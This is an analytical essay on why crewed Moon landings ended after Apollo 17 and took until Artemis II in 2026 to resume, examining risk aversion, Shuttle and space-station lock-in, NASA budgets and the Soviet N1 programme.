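The modest claim seems right, but governments do sometimes return to places that earn them nothing. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 and Robert Falcon Scott a month later, both for glory, and nobody stood there again for 44 years. In October 1956 the US Navy landed an aeroplane at the Pole, and within months Americans were living there in a scientific station that has been occupied ever since. The Pole was still unprofitable, but aircraft had made it much easier to reach, and governments had found new reasons to be there, including science and rivalry with the Soviet Union.

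Similarly, nobody had made money from sending people to the Moon by April 2026, but Artemis II flew anyway, so the lack of an economic return was not enough by itself to keep crews at home. It did mean crews had to wait for a government with another reason to pay, and Artemis still largely depends on one. SpaceX and Blue Origin have put some of their own money into its landers, but NASA is still the customer both are counting on.

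## Risk aversion and the loss of crews

A common explanation for the long gap in crewed missions to the Moon is that Americans became unwilling to risk astronauts' lives. People who argue this usually point to the loss of two Space Shuttles. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up about sixteen minutes before its planned landing on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

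The losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia* cannot explain why the Moon flights ended, because the last crew left the Moon thirteen years before *Challenger* and thirty years before *Columbia*. The two accidents could at most have prolonged a halt that had already begun. But Apollo 13, an earlier accident in which nobody died, came before some of the decisions that ended the flights.

### Apollo 13 and the landings NASA gave up

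On 13 April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded in Apollo 13's service module, the part of the spacecraft that supplied the crew's capsule with power, oxygen and propulsion. The three astronauts were about 200,000 miles from Earth. They moved into the lunar module, used its engine, batteries and oxygen to get around the Moon and back, and splashed down on 17 April. If the tank had exploded on the way home from a landing, after they had discarded the lunar module, they would have died.

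Less than five months after the Apollo 13 accident, NASA gave up two landings. According to Logsdon, it proposed the cut both to save money and to avoid risk, and a White House alarmed by the accident quickly accepted. The accident could therefore have influenced the cancellations of September 1970, but it came too late to explain the decisions to stop making Saturn Vs and to drop Apollo 20, which NASA had announced that January.

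Even in September, risk was probably the lesser reason. Paine said he wanted to save resources for whatever followed Apollo. AmericaSpace's *A Nation of Quitters* reports that NASA had also considered flying four landings, pausing for Skylab, and flying the last two in 1974. Managers who mainly feared losing a crew would have had little reason to consider this, since a landing in 1974 would have been about as dangerous as one in 1972.

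Some managers did fear losing a crew, though. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's crewed-flight centre in Houston, wanted to end the Moon flights "before we lose someone". Logsdon dates this to soon after Apollo 11, so his worry began before Apollo 13. If anything, the flights were getting safer as crews and engineers gained practice. Gilruth had accepted the danger while NASA was trying to make the first landing, but stopped accepting it when another landing would achieve much less.

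The same danger can matter much more after a success, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose officials value the first landing at 100 points and a later one at 12. Each flight costs 5 points in money. One flight in ten loses its crew, which officials count as a loss of 90 points, or an average of 9 per flight. Money and risk together come to 14 points, which is far less than the first landing is worth but slightly more than the later one is worth, so officials stop. If the later flight were perfectly safe, they would fly it, because they would have only the 5 points in money to consider. The danger changes their decision about the later flight only because they value that flight so little.

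After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, the government fixed the spacecraft and went on to the Moon. Nobody died on Apollo 13, yet the accident helped to shorten the programme. If fear of deaths had been the only reason, the fire should have had the greater effect.

Chris Kraft, who succeeded Gilruth in Houston, later wrote that even Gilruth would have backed the extra landings had he known that astronauts would stay in low Earth orbit for half a century. This is a colleague's guess, made with hindsight, but it fits the way Gilruth was weighing one more landing against the danger. He did not realise that he was also helping to decide whether anyone would go back in his lifetime.

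### Nixon's attempt to cancel Apollo 16 and 17

Nixon had lost interest in further landings by December 1969, four months before the Apollo 13 accident. Logsdon reports that Nixon became emotionally involved in the crew's fate and feared that later missions would kill astronauts. But he was also wary of seeming to quit, and the flights continued. Logsdon, drawing on archives, writes that the accident "only added risk avoidance to lack of interest". Nixon slept through the launch of Apollo 15 in July 1971, and the White House felt obliged to announce that he had followed it closely. He was already urging his staff to find ways to cancel Apollo 16 and 17.

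When Edward David became Nixon's science adviser in September 1970, the two flights were in danger of being cancelled. In *Advice for President Richard Nixon*, David (2005) recalled that the reason was "essentially political". Nixon would be up for re-election in November 1972, and his political staff worried that an accident on Apollo 17 would hurt his chances. Callahan likewise reports that Nixon wanted to cancel both missions for fear that something would go wrong and damage his campaign.

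A president can fear astronauts dying or fear being blamed for it. Delaying a mission by a few weeks does not make the crew safer, but it protects the president politically if the launch moves past election day. Apollo 17 was due about a month before the vote, and David says he suggested postponing it until December. He argued that Apollo 16 would fly too early to have much influence on the election.

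David was speaking 34 years after the event and may have misremembered the postponement. According to AmericaSpace, the schedule that Paine announced in September 1970 already ran to December 1972, which would have left nothing to postpone. But AmericaSpace may have mistaken the eventual launch dates for the original plan. Either way, Apollo 17 took off on 7 December 1972, exactly a month after Nixon won.

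David also argued for the flights in a memo to Nixon, saying that the nation had bought everything for them except the fuel and should go ahead for the sake of the knowledge. Thomas Gold, a Cornell astronomer, had helped his case by comparing the cancellations of 1970 to buying a Rolls-Royce and then not using it because you can't afford the petrol. The two missions provided most of the hours that astronauts worked on the Moon.

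David claims only that his memo "had some effect", which seems fair. The documents give stronger evidence that Weinberger's warning influenced Nixon, because Nixon agreed at the time that cancellation would look like national decline. Nixon therefore risked blame whether he flew the missions or cancelled them. The timing of Apollo 17 helped settle the decision. It was due after the election, so an accident could no longer lose him the presidency, while cancelling it would have made him look like a quitter during the campaign.

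### How dangerous the flights were

Apollo crews had about a 1 in 10 chance of dying and Shuttle crews about 1 in 70, according to estimates NASA's inspector general published in March 2026. For the first two Artemis landings, NASA's threshold for the risk of losing the crew is about 1 in 30 over the whole mission (Spaceflight Now, *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*).

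If the chance of losing a crew is p on each flight, the chance of losing at least one crew in n flights is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This table applies the formula to ten flights.

| Programme | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | What the figure is | Chance of at least one loss in ten flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Estimate | 65% |
| Space Shuttle | 1 in 70 | Actual record | 13% |
| Artemis landings | 1 in 30 | Threshold set by NASA | 29% |

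The Shuttle program lost two orbiters and their crews in 135 flights, but the loss rate depends on when it is calculated. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, so the rate was 1 in 25 after the 1986 accident and about 1 in 57 after the 2003 accident.

Apollo's figure has to be an estimate, because no crew died on the way to the Moon or back. Its nine flights there are consistent with odds of 1 in 10, which would produce nine flights in a row without a loss about 39 per cent of the time. The same odds suggest that Gilruth's fear was reasonable. With six landings still planned after Apollo 13, NASA would have had a 47 per cent chance of losing at least one crew. Cutting two of the six reduced this to 34 per cent, and cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well would have reduced it to 19 per cent.

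On these figures, NASA is willing to accept more than twice the risk for a Moon landing today that Shuttle crews actually faced in low Earth orbit. Operations at the Moon account for about three quarters of the Artemis allowance, or a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* points out that NASA also knows it could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the surface. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country has become too timid to leave low Earth orbit.

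The comparison is imperfect because the Shuttle's figure includes every mistake people made while flying it, whereas a threshold is compared with a calculation that includes only the failures engineers have thought of. The true risk of an Artemis landing could be well above 1 in 30.

### What the Shuttle accidents changed

The US government does not seem to have been preoccupied with astronaut deaths when it approved the Shuttle, less than two years after Apollo 13. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003), early planners thought an escape system unnecessary because they expected the Shuttle to operate much like an airliner. NASA fitted two ejection seats for the first four orbital flights, in 1981 and 1982, and then deactivated them. From the fifth flight until the loss of *Challenger*, crews of four or more flew with no means of escape.

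After *Challenger*, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the booster rocket joint that had failed and added an escape pole that crews could use only if the Shuttle was in a controlled glide. President Ronald Reagan stopped the Shuttle from launching most commercial satellites and approved a replacement for *Challenger*. These changes all concerned how the United States flew to low Earth orbit. They did not cancel a Moon mission, since none was scheduled.

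Politicians still proposed crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit after the *Challenger* accident. In 1986 a national commission on space recommended settling the Moon and Mars. In July 1989, ten months after the Shuttle resumed flying, President George H. W. Bush proposed sending people back to the Moon and on to Mars. NASA's share of civilian spending was rising in those years, partly to pay for the recovery from *Challenger*.

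If anything, NASA became too relaxed again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle's managers and engineers had been "clearly overconfident" before the second accident. During *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Managers treated this as a familiar maintenance problem, and hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry.

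NASA grounded the Shuttle again, for almost thirty months. This time the investigators examined more than the vehicle. In *A Look Ahead*, the Board observed that since the 1970s no government had given NASA a "compelling mission" that required sending people into space. Apollo had served the country's central interests in the Cold War, and nothing since had justified spending on that scale. The Board saw the lack of an ambitious goal as in effect a policy rather than an oversight, because national leaders had had many opportunities to agree on one and had never done so.

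The Board's finding is about a missing purpose, not fear. All the members agreed that Americans should continue to fly in Earth orbit and eventually go beyond it. They warned that spaceflight would always be dangerous, and urged NASA and the public to be realistic about its risks and rewards. One member, Logsdon, was already a leading historian of Apollo, so the finding and his own writing about the missing purpose are not independent evidence. But the other members also signed the report, in which they listed the lack of an agreed national vision among the organisational causes of the accident, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

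In August 2003 the Board did not expect a guiding vision for space any time soon, but President George W. Bush announced one on 14 January 2004, less than a year after the accident. Under the plan, which his successor abandoned, NASA was to finish the space station, retire the Shuttle by 2010 and return people to the Moon by 2020. The government had responded to the loss of a crew by choosing a riskier destination. If the loss had made it too cautious to explore, it would more likely have kept astronauts close to home or stopped flying them.

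The loss of *Columbia* seems to have helped bring this about. The Board wanted the Shuttle replaced as soon as possible and every part of it recertified before it flew past 2010, which made keeping it less attractive. The deaths also made it harder not to ask what astronauts were risking their lives for. SpaceNews credits the Board with starting a chain of events that has since affected all American human exploration. The timing supports this, though an accident can prompt a president to announce a plan without giving later governments much reason to pay for it.

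### The heat shield and the price of caution

The better argument for risk aversion as a cause is that safety requirements delay each flight and make it more expensive, even when nobody decides against flying. The Orion capsule's heat shield is a recent example.

The outer layer of the Orion capsule's heat shield chars and wears away during re-entry, carrying heat off with it. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, engineers found that pieces of the charred material had broken off instead of wearing away evenly as expected. They eventually worked out that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. In December 2024, NASA decided to keep the shield already fitted for Artemis II and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. It also moved the flight's target date, already delayed from November 2024 to September 2025, to April 2026.

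Ground systems alone cost about $800 million over the seventeen-month delay, going by the inspector general's yearly figure, although NASA would have needed some of that work for later flights anyway. The shield caused only part of the delay. Orion's life-support system also needed work, and in early 2026 propellant leaks and a fault in the rocket's upper stage used up the time that NASA had gained by aiming for February.

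Apollo's managers had moved much faster than Artemis's, who took almost three and a half years to get from their first test flight to their first crewed flight. On the second test flight of the Saturn V, in April 1968, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. The next Saturn V launched eight and a half months later and sent three people around the Moon. They had no lunar module to use as a lifeboat, so a failure like Apollo 13's would have killed them. NASA had a much larger share of the federal budget then, and a deadline a year away, so extra caution is only part of the difference.

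NASA delayed Artemis II but did not cancel it, and still flew the crew behind a heat shield of a type that had problems on its previous flight. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected on Artemis II.

The landers will be a harder test. Apollo's lunar module had only one engine for leaving the Moon, and NASA accepted that the crew would die there if it failed. NASA now wants its landers to survive any single failure without catastrophe. A stuck lift is one such failure. The crew of SpaceX's lander will live about 35 metres above the ground, and Spaceflight Now reports that if the lift sticks while they are outside, they currently have no other way back in. NASA ranks this among the programme's top risks, and SpaceX is working on an alternative. NASA also plans an uncrewed landing first, which it never did with Apollo's lunar module.

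## Lock-in to the Shuttle and the space station

From 1981 to 2011 NASA flew its astronauts on the Shuttle, which could not leave low Earth orbit, and from 1998 it used the Shuttle mostly to build and supply a space station there. Many people think the Shuttle and the station kept crews away from the Moon by using up the money and workforce needed to return. This would be an example of lock-in, in which an earlier choice persists because its fixed costs, suppliers and beneficiaries make it hard to abandon.

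### What economists mean by lock-in

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why people still type on a keyboard layout from the 1870s. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Each new machine and trained typist made switching more expensive.

W. Brian Arthur, an economist, put the idea into mathematics in 1989. Suppose buyers choose one after another between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, but each earlier buyer of a technology also adds a point to its value. For someone who prefers B,

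value of A − value of B = (earlier buyers of A − earlier buyers of B) − 10

If chance puts A more than ten buyers ahead, even people who prefer B will buy A. Every later buyer also chooses A, so its lead keeps growing whether or not it is better.

Arthur's model has many independent buyers, whereas NASA is a single agency funded by Congress. David's account is closer to NASA's case, because he stressed equipment and skills that were suited to each other and expensive to change. Lock-in is also not always a mistake. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that a better keyboard than QWERTY existed.

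People easily confuse lock-in with sunk-cost reasoning and with preference. A firm is locked in to its old accounting software if retraining the staff would cost more than new software would save. If the manager keeps the old software because the firm paid a million dollars for it, she is making the sunk-cost error, since the money is gone whatever she does. Or she may keep it because she likes it. If someone offered to retrain the staff for free, a manager who was only locked in would switch, but a manager with either of the other reasons would not.

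### How the Shuttle and the station tied up the money

Nixon approved the Shuttle in 1972 without saying where it should go. The historian Walter McDougall, whom Logsdon quotes, said that Apollo meant choosing the Moon and building whatever could reach it, while the Shuttle meant "building a technology and going wherever it could take us". Alexander Flax, a Nixon adviser who chaired a panel on the Shuttle, had reported in October 1971 that most of its members doubted the programme could work without the kind of long-term national commitment that had sustained Apollo. He thought that undertaking such a large and risky project under a fixed budget ceiling "does not bode well for the future".

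NASA then needed missions for the Shuttle, which it had designed to be cost-effective at one flight a week. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009, called that goal "never credible" because there was never money for so many payloads (Bergin 2007, *Griffin maps out NASA’s moon and Mars plans up to 2057*). A space station would give the Shuttle a destination. Logsdon thinks the 1972 decision to build the Shuttle carried with it a later decision to build a station. NASA and its contractors were already seriously planning one before the first Shuttle flight in 1981, according to Spaceflight History's *Bridging the Gap Between Space Station and Mars*. President Reagan announced a station in January 1984 and gave NASA ten years to finish it.

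The first piece of the station did not reach orbit until 1998. By then the two programmes depended on each other. Engineers had designed the station assuming the Shuttle would bring its parts, supplies and spares, so NASA could not retire the Shuttle until the station was nearly complete. Griffin wrote in 2007 that the agency had no other way to finish it.

Both programmes had high fixed costs. *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation*, the 2009 report of the Augustine committee, found that the Shuttle cost about $3 billion a year, of which about $1.5 billion was fixed. The fixed part covered most of the cost of running the launch site in Florida, a mission control centre in Houston, engine test stands in Mississippi and a factory in Louisiana. Logsdon calls the Shuttle and the station "mortgages" on NASA's budget because NASA had to pay for them every year, whatever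 else it wanted to do.

Many people depended on those payments. More than 12,500 worked on the Shuttle in 2009, and only 1,500 of them were civil servants likely to keep their jobs when it stopped flying. The American part of the station programme involved over 100,000 people in 37 states and some 500 contractor sites. Members of Congress from those states had a reason to protect the programmes, and the committee noted that NASA often lacked the authority to shrink its own workforce or close facilities. When Griffin tried to shift the agency from low Earth orbit to exploration, the trade-offs brought him into conflict with groups that strongly disagreed with his priorities, according to a study for the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

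Exploration was easier to cut than the Shuttle or the station. Early in 2007, according to a NASA budget briefing, the House of Representatives voted to give human spaceflight about $677 million less than the president had requested, and directed that $577 million of the reduction, or 85 per cent, come from exploration. Congress could delay a rocket that was still being designed without stranding anyone in orbit or breaking a promise to the station's foreign partners.

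### The sums for 2010, 2011 and 2016

In 2009 the government planned to spend $99 billion on human spaceflight over ten years, or about $9.9 billion a year. The Shuttle took about $3 billion a year. The committee estimated that running the station for five extra years, from 2016 to 2020, would cost $13.7 billion, or about $2.7 billion a year. That figure is probably a little high for 2010 because it allows for later inflation, but using it as an approximation leaves only roughly $4 billion a year for everything else.

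| Year | Human spaceflight | Shuttle | Station | Remainder | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $9.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.2 billion | Planned exploration budget: $4.0 billion |
| 2011 | $9.9 billion | none | $2.7 billion | $7.2 billion | Planned exploration budget: $6.1 billion |
| 2016 | about $9 billion | none | none | about $9 billion | Needed for the Moon plan: about $14 billion |

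The planned exploration budgets come from the committee's instructions, which AIP's *Augustine Committee on Budget Finding, and Human and Robotic Space Flight* (2009) reproduces. The first two rows use the ten-year average, and the remainder also had to cover communications, launch support and similar costs. In 2010 NASA had about $4 billion to develop a capsule and a rocket for reaching low Earth orbit, and eventually a much larger rocket and a lander. These were the parts of Constellation, the programme NASA began after President George W. Bush's announcement in 2004.

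The committee estimated that retiring the Shuttle would free only about $1.6 billion a year of the $3 billion, because Constellation would have to take over most of the cost of the launch site, the test stands and the factory. It concluded that NASA could afford either to build a major new system or to operate one, but not both.

Leaving low Earth orbit was awkward because NASA had to stop flying the Shuttle before it could pay for a new vehicle. The committee expected the United States to spend at least seven years unable to launch its own astronauts, buying seats from Russia in the meantime. The gap lasted almost nine years, from July 2011 to May 2020. A president who did not want that gap on his record could avoid it by keeping the existing program.

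The row for 2016 is harder to reconcile with lock-in. Under the plan, the Shuttle would have been retired for years, and NASA would have brought the station down that January or soon after. NASA would no longer have been paying for either program, but the Moon plan would still have been $5 billion a year short.

### What the Augustine committee tested

President Barack Obama's White House set up the committee in 2009 and gave it ninety days. Its ten members included astronauts, scientists and company executives. The committee was to present options without recommending one, and at least two options had to fit the planned budget. That budget would stay flat or fall until 2014, then grow by 1.4 per cent a year, less than the 2.4 per cent inflation the committee expected.

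The members narrowed some 3,000 combinations of rockets, destinations and retirement dates down to five. They then asked the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to estimate when each would deliver. Its analysts raised the project managers' cost estimates in line with past NASA programmes, in which development had cost on average 51 per cent more than managers had estimated at an early design review. They made smaller increases for projects that were further along. They reported costs at 65 per cent confidence, meaning a 65 per cent chance that the money would be enough.

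Two of the five options kept to the planned budget, and two others would have used a larger budget to go to the Moon. In each pair, one option would have ended the station in 2016 and the other would have kept it until 2020.

| | Planned budget | Rising to $3 billion a year more by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Station ends in 2016** | No money for a lander until well into the 2030s, if ever | Landing in the mid-2020s |
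| **Station kept to 2020** | No money for a landing within two decades | Landing in the mid-2020s |

The fifth option also needed the extra money but sent crews to asteroids and other places in deep space before any landing. The committee looked for a cheaper rocket or an easier destination that would fit the planned budget and found none. It concluded that human exploration beyond low Earth orbit was "not viable" without more money.

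In these estimates, the extra $3 billion made far more difference than giving up the station. One version of the plan in the bottom right-hand corner even kept the Shuttle flying until 2015 and still reached the Moon by the mid-2020s. The comparison is imperfect because the options that kept the station also saved money by buying crew flights to it from private companies. But if lock-in to the Shuttle and the station had been the only obstacle, giving them up should have helped much more than it did.

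Griffin objected to the review committee's conclusions, asking the House Science Committee in September 2009 why the reviewers had not favoured the simplest option, funding the existing plan. He pointed out that Sally Ride, a former astronaut on the review committee, had said Constellation was performing close to what NASA had advertised. Two years earlier, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Administrator Michael Griffin Provides Exclusive Online Commentary and Analysis*, he had argued that American exploration faltered after Apollo because of poor decisions, not lack of funds. A fall in expected funding helps reconcile his two positions. In 2005 NASA expected exploration eventually to receive about $10 billion a year, but by 2009 the forecast was about $7 billion.

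In 2010 Obama promised NASA as a whole an extra $6 billion over five years, or $1.2 billion a year. An extra $3 billion a year would have raised NASA's budget by about a sixth, but federal spending by less than a tenth of one per cent. The Shuttle and the station could crowd out exploration only because presidents and Congress kept NASA's total budget where it was. They could have paid to end the lock-in at any time, but did not think it worth the money.

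The committee's case for keeping the station mixed lock-in with sunk-cost reasoning. Its members warned that "sunk costs can never be used as a reason not to change". Yet they also called it unwise to bring the station down after 25 years of planning and assembly and only five of full use, which sounds very like counting sunk costs. Their other reasons concerned the consequences of leaving, which would have mattered just as much however little had been spent on the station. The United States would lose the trust of its partners, private companies would lose a market for cargo flights, and the disposal alone would cost at least $2 billion. NASA also could not simply leave the station empty and return later, because a station without a crew was about five times as likely to be lost.

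### The dates

Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972. By then NASA had suspended Saturn V production and canceled three Moon landings, so lock-in to the Shuttle cannot have caused the end of Apollo.

The expectation of a new programme could still have contributed. NASA's leaders cancelled two landings in September 1970 partly to free money for future projects, and they were already thinking about low Earth orbit. AmericaSpace reports that one use they suggested for the two spare Saturn Vs was to launch a large space station some time after Skylab. But in 1970 the Shuttle had no fleet, no standing workforce and no contractors whose business depended on it, so giving up the landings to make room for new projects was a choice, not a result of lock-in.

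In 1970 the Saturn V already had factories, suppliers and thousands of workers, and the government dropped it anyway. If such interests can keep a programme going for decades, why did they not save this one? A plausible answer is that they did not need to, because the Shuttle gave work to the same places. The Louisiana factory that had assembled the Saturn V's first stage went on to build the Shuttle's fuel tanks, the Florida site launched both vehicles, and the Houston centre ran both sets of flights. Logsdon quotes a 2012 review that found NASA still supporting a large, ageing infrastructure from the height of Apollo. The people who depended on NASA seem to have been attached to its centres and contracts, so they could accept a change of rocket.

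Lock-in explains the middle of the long gap much better than the start. From the mid-1980s until 2011, the Shuttle and the space station took a large share of a limited budget. If they had been the only obstacle, crews should have left low Earth orbit some years after the Shuttle retired in July 2011. None did until April 2026, almost fifteen years later. Some delay was to be expected because a new rocket takes most of a decade to build, but Apollo went from Kennedy's speech to a landing in eight years.

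The station was still flying throughout those years, so only one of the two long-term spending commitments, the Shuttle, had ended. But the station was also still flying when Artemis II launched in April 2026. Paying for a station evidently slows exploration but doesn't make it impossible.

### A rocket written into law

People who blame lock-in can reply that it outlasted the Shuttle. Obama tried to cancel Constellation in 2010. Congress then passed the NASA Authorization Act, which he signed that October and which ordered NASA to build the Space Launch System. The law required a core that could lift 70 to 100 tons into low Earth orbit, and later 130 tons with an upper stage. It set the end of 2016 as the goal for having the core ready.

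The law also required NASA to extend or modify existing contracts where practicable, and to draw on the workforce, engines, tank technology and solid-fuel boosters of the Shuttle and Constellation. NASA therefore designed the Space Launch System, which critics nicknamed the Senate Launch System, with Shuttle engines and a lengthened version of the Shuttle's boosters. NASA's contractors build the core in the Louisiana factory that made the Shuttle's external tanks.

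The Augustine committee had laid out this choice a year earlier. Compared with the big new rocket NASA was then planning, a rocket based closely on the Shuttle would be cheaper to develop and would keep more of the workforce together, but it would cost more to fly. A larger version of the rockets private companies were already launching for the military might be cheaper to run, but NASA would have to restructure and give up much of its own ability to build launchers. Congress preferred the Shuttle-based option for its continuity with the existing program.

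That preference does not prove that jobs were the only motive. NASA was about to lose thousands of skilled people, and the committee worried that their knowledge would go with them. By 2009 NASA had also closed the production line for the Shuttle's fuel tanks, with one spare left over, and reopening it for a few more flights would not have been worth the cost. A legislator who wanted a large rocket soon had honest reasons to use the existing parts and workforce. But the law named the technologies to use instead of only requiring a rocket that could reach the Moon, which left NASA little room to choose a cheaper rocket later.

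The result looks like lock-in. The Space Launch System first flew in November 2022, six years after its target date. For most of the 2010s NASA paid for a rocket and a capsule but not a lander, and it did not choose a company to build one until April 2021. Engineering trouble and thin funding would also have caused delays, so the choice of suppliers does not account for all six years.

But unlike the Shuttle, the Space Launch System was designed to leave low Earth orbit. The same interests that had once kept funding in low Earth orbit programs now had a reason to defend a Moon rocket, and NASA kept building it under three presidents with different plans for it. Lock-in probably made the return slower and more expensive after 2011, but it may also have helped ensure there was a rocket to return on.

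### Keeping the Saturn V

Griffin thought the United States could have avoided this by keeping Apollo's vehicles. In his 2007 essay he imagined two Moon landings a year, four other crewed flights a year to a small station, and a new station module every five years. He put the cost at $6.3 billion a year in 2000 dollars. NASA's budget from 1974 to 1988 averaged $10.5 billion a year, and human spaceflight would normally have received about 60 per cent of that, or $6.3 billion. The plan would therefore have used the whole human spaceflight budget, leaving nothing for an overrun or a new vehicle.

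Bell (2007), in *The Griffin Space Fantasy*, disputed Griffin's figures because they relied on a general measure of inflation, which is too low for an agency that buys hand-built machines from highly paid engineers. Using NASA's own index, Bell put an Apollo mission at $3.6 billion in 2000 dollars instead of $2.4 billion. Two missions a year would then cost about $7.3 billion and the station flights another $2.3 billion. Bell's own tables put NASA's 1975 budget at $12 billion, so this $9.6 billion programme would have taken four fifths of it, a third more than the 60 per cent share. He wrongly concluded that it would cost well over the entire budget.

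NASA might have been able to afford one landing a year. On Bell's figures, one landing and the station flights would have cost $5.9 billion, against $7.2 billion available in 1975, but this assumes that flying half as often costs half as much, which is unlikely. If half of the $7.3 billion for two landings was fixed, a single landing would have cost about $5.4 billion, or $7.7 billion with the station, slightly more than NASA had. Selenian Boondocks' *The Next 50 Years* (2007) makes the same point without figures. It argues that the Saturn V's overheads were so high that it would have taken most of the money for crewed flight for decades, "kind of like Shuttle". The post favors keeping the smaller Saturn IB instead and spending some of the savings on learning to refuel spacecraft in orbit.

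At the same budget, the United States could perhaps have kept the Saturn V and landed on the Moon once a year if it had given up the Shuttle and settled for a very modest station. This was still barely feasible in January 1972, since NASA did not begin to phase out its ability to build the rockets until a year later. But it would have needed a president willing to restart a production line for more Moon flights, and a few months earlier Nixon had been looking for ways to cancel two missions whose rockets he already had. If he had kept the Saturn V for some other reason, he would most likely have used it as NASA had suggested in 1970, to put another station into low Earth orbit.

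## Tests from the Soviet Union, later Moon plans and the 2026 return

Nixon's loss of interest, the opinion polls and the Shuttle all belong to the same few years of American politics, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Soviet Union abandoned its crewed lunar programme in May 1974, seventeen months after Apollo 17 returned, even though it had no elected president to lose interest, no polls that its leaders had to heed and no Shuttle at the time.

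### The N1 rocket

Soviet leaders entered the Moon race late. Sergei Korolev, who ran the country's largest missile and space firm, won approval for a series of heavy rockets in 1960, but their purposes were vague and ranged from military uses to a flight to Mars, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Khrushchev did not approve a Moon landing until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress. One cosmonaut was to land while a second stayed in lunar orbit.

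Korolev's rocket, the N1, needed 30 engines on its first stage because each had less than a quarter of the thrust of a Saturn V engine. If each engine had a 1 in 100 chance of exploding and destroying the rocket, the chance of losing the rocket would be 5 per cent with five engines, as on the Saturn V's first stage, and 26 per cent with thirty. Engineers could have found many of the faults by firing the whole stage on the ground, but they didn't have the money or time to build a test stand, so they tested it by launching it. All four launches, from February 1969 to November 1972, failed before the first stage finished burning. On the second, thirteen days before Apollo 11 took off, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.

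Money was short partly because the organisations that built space hardware also built nuclear missiles, and the military, which largely controlled the funding, put missiles first. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet programme, lists him, his successor Andrei Grechko and a commander of the missile forces as opponents of crewed spaceflight in general. Designers also wasted some of the money they had. Valentin Glushko, who had lost the contract for the N1's engines, helped win approval in 1967 for a rival Moon rocket, which the government soon cancelled.

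In early May 1974 Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry, called a meeting to decide the N1's future. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* reports that he invited neither Vasily Mishin, who had led the project since Korolev's death in 1966, nor the designer of the engines. Those present doubted that the engines would ever be reliable enough and supported ending the project, though one of them, Yuri Mozhorin, reportedly argued for a fifth launch first because new engines had greatly improved the odds of success. The government ended the programme by a decree of 21 May and replaced Mishin with Glushko, who scrapped two fully assembled rockets and parts for as many as seven others. The fifth launch had been due in the last quarter of the year, according to *New Secrets of Huge Soviet Moon Rocket Revealed*, though other accounts say August.

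### Which explanations survive the Soviet case

The N1's failures are the obvious reason no cosmonaut reached the Moon, and the United States had no equivalent problem, but they don't fully explain why the Soviet government gave up. It had already built the next N1, with better engines, and chose not to test it. NASA under Paine had also left rockets unused in 1970, although nobody doubted that they would fly.

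The desire for prestige explains much of this. I. B. Afanasyev, who wrote a history of Soviet crewed spacecraft in the early 1990s, thought the leadership had dropped the programme because it expected "no gains other than political gains" (Readex's *Mishin Control* (2017) quotes him in translation). He was angry about the loss of the work and was describing other people's motives, but the fate of Zond, a separate Soviet project, supports his view. Zond was meant to send two cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. Two uncrewed Zonds made the trip in autumn 1968, but both had serious failures on the way back, so officials cancelled a crewed flight planned for early December. Apollo 8 went around the Moon that Christmas. Soviet leaders then lost interest in Zond, and by the end of 1970 they had cancelled it without flying a crew.

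The landing project is harder to explain by a wish to be first, because it continued for almost five years after Apollo 11. One possible reason is that its engineers had moved on to a more difficult goal, staying on the surface much longer than Apollo crews had. A programme with hundreds of subcontractors also takes time to stop. Either way, Soviet leaders do not seem to have considered a landing worthless as soon as they had lost the race.

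At the May meeting, Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Academy of Sciences, admitted that no scientific project justified the N1 and said the Moon was no longer a priority for scientists. The lack of another reason to go to the Moon therefore mattered in Moscow as it did in Washington.

Public opinion cannot have mattered much, since the government kept the programme secret and denied that it existed. The broader explanation that other priorities took the money still holds, but the competing priority was missiles rather than social programmes. The role of launch cost is harder to judge. Jones lists three Soviet rockets as cheaper per kilogram than the Saturn V, but none could launch a landing mission by itself, and Soviet prices are difficult to convert into dollars.

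The Soviet Union probably lost its chance to be first around the Moon because it feared losing a crew, given how its plans for a crewed Zond flight ended. That fear did not end the Moon landing project. Work on the N1 rocket continued after accidents killed one cosmonaut in 1967 and three in 1971.

The Soviet case gives less support to the lock-in argument. The N1's workforce and suppliers had strong reasons to defend it. Officers at the launch site met through the night and wrote a protest to the party, and the head of a major contractor sent his own, but neither had any effect. As in the United States, some of the facilities were reused, in this case for the Soviet shuttle Buran.

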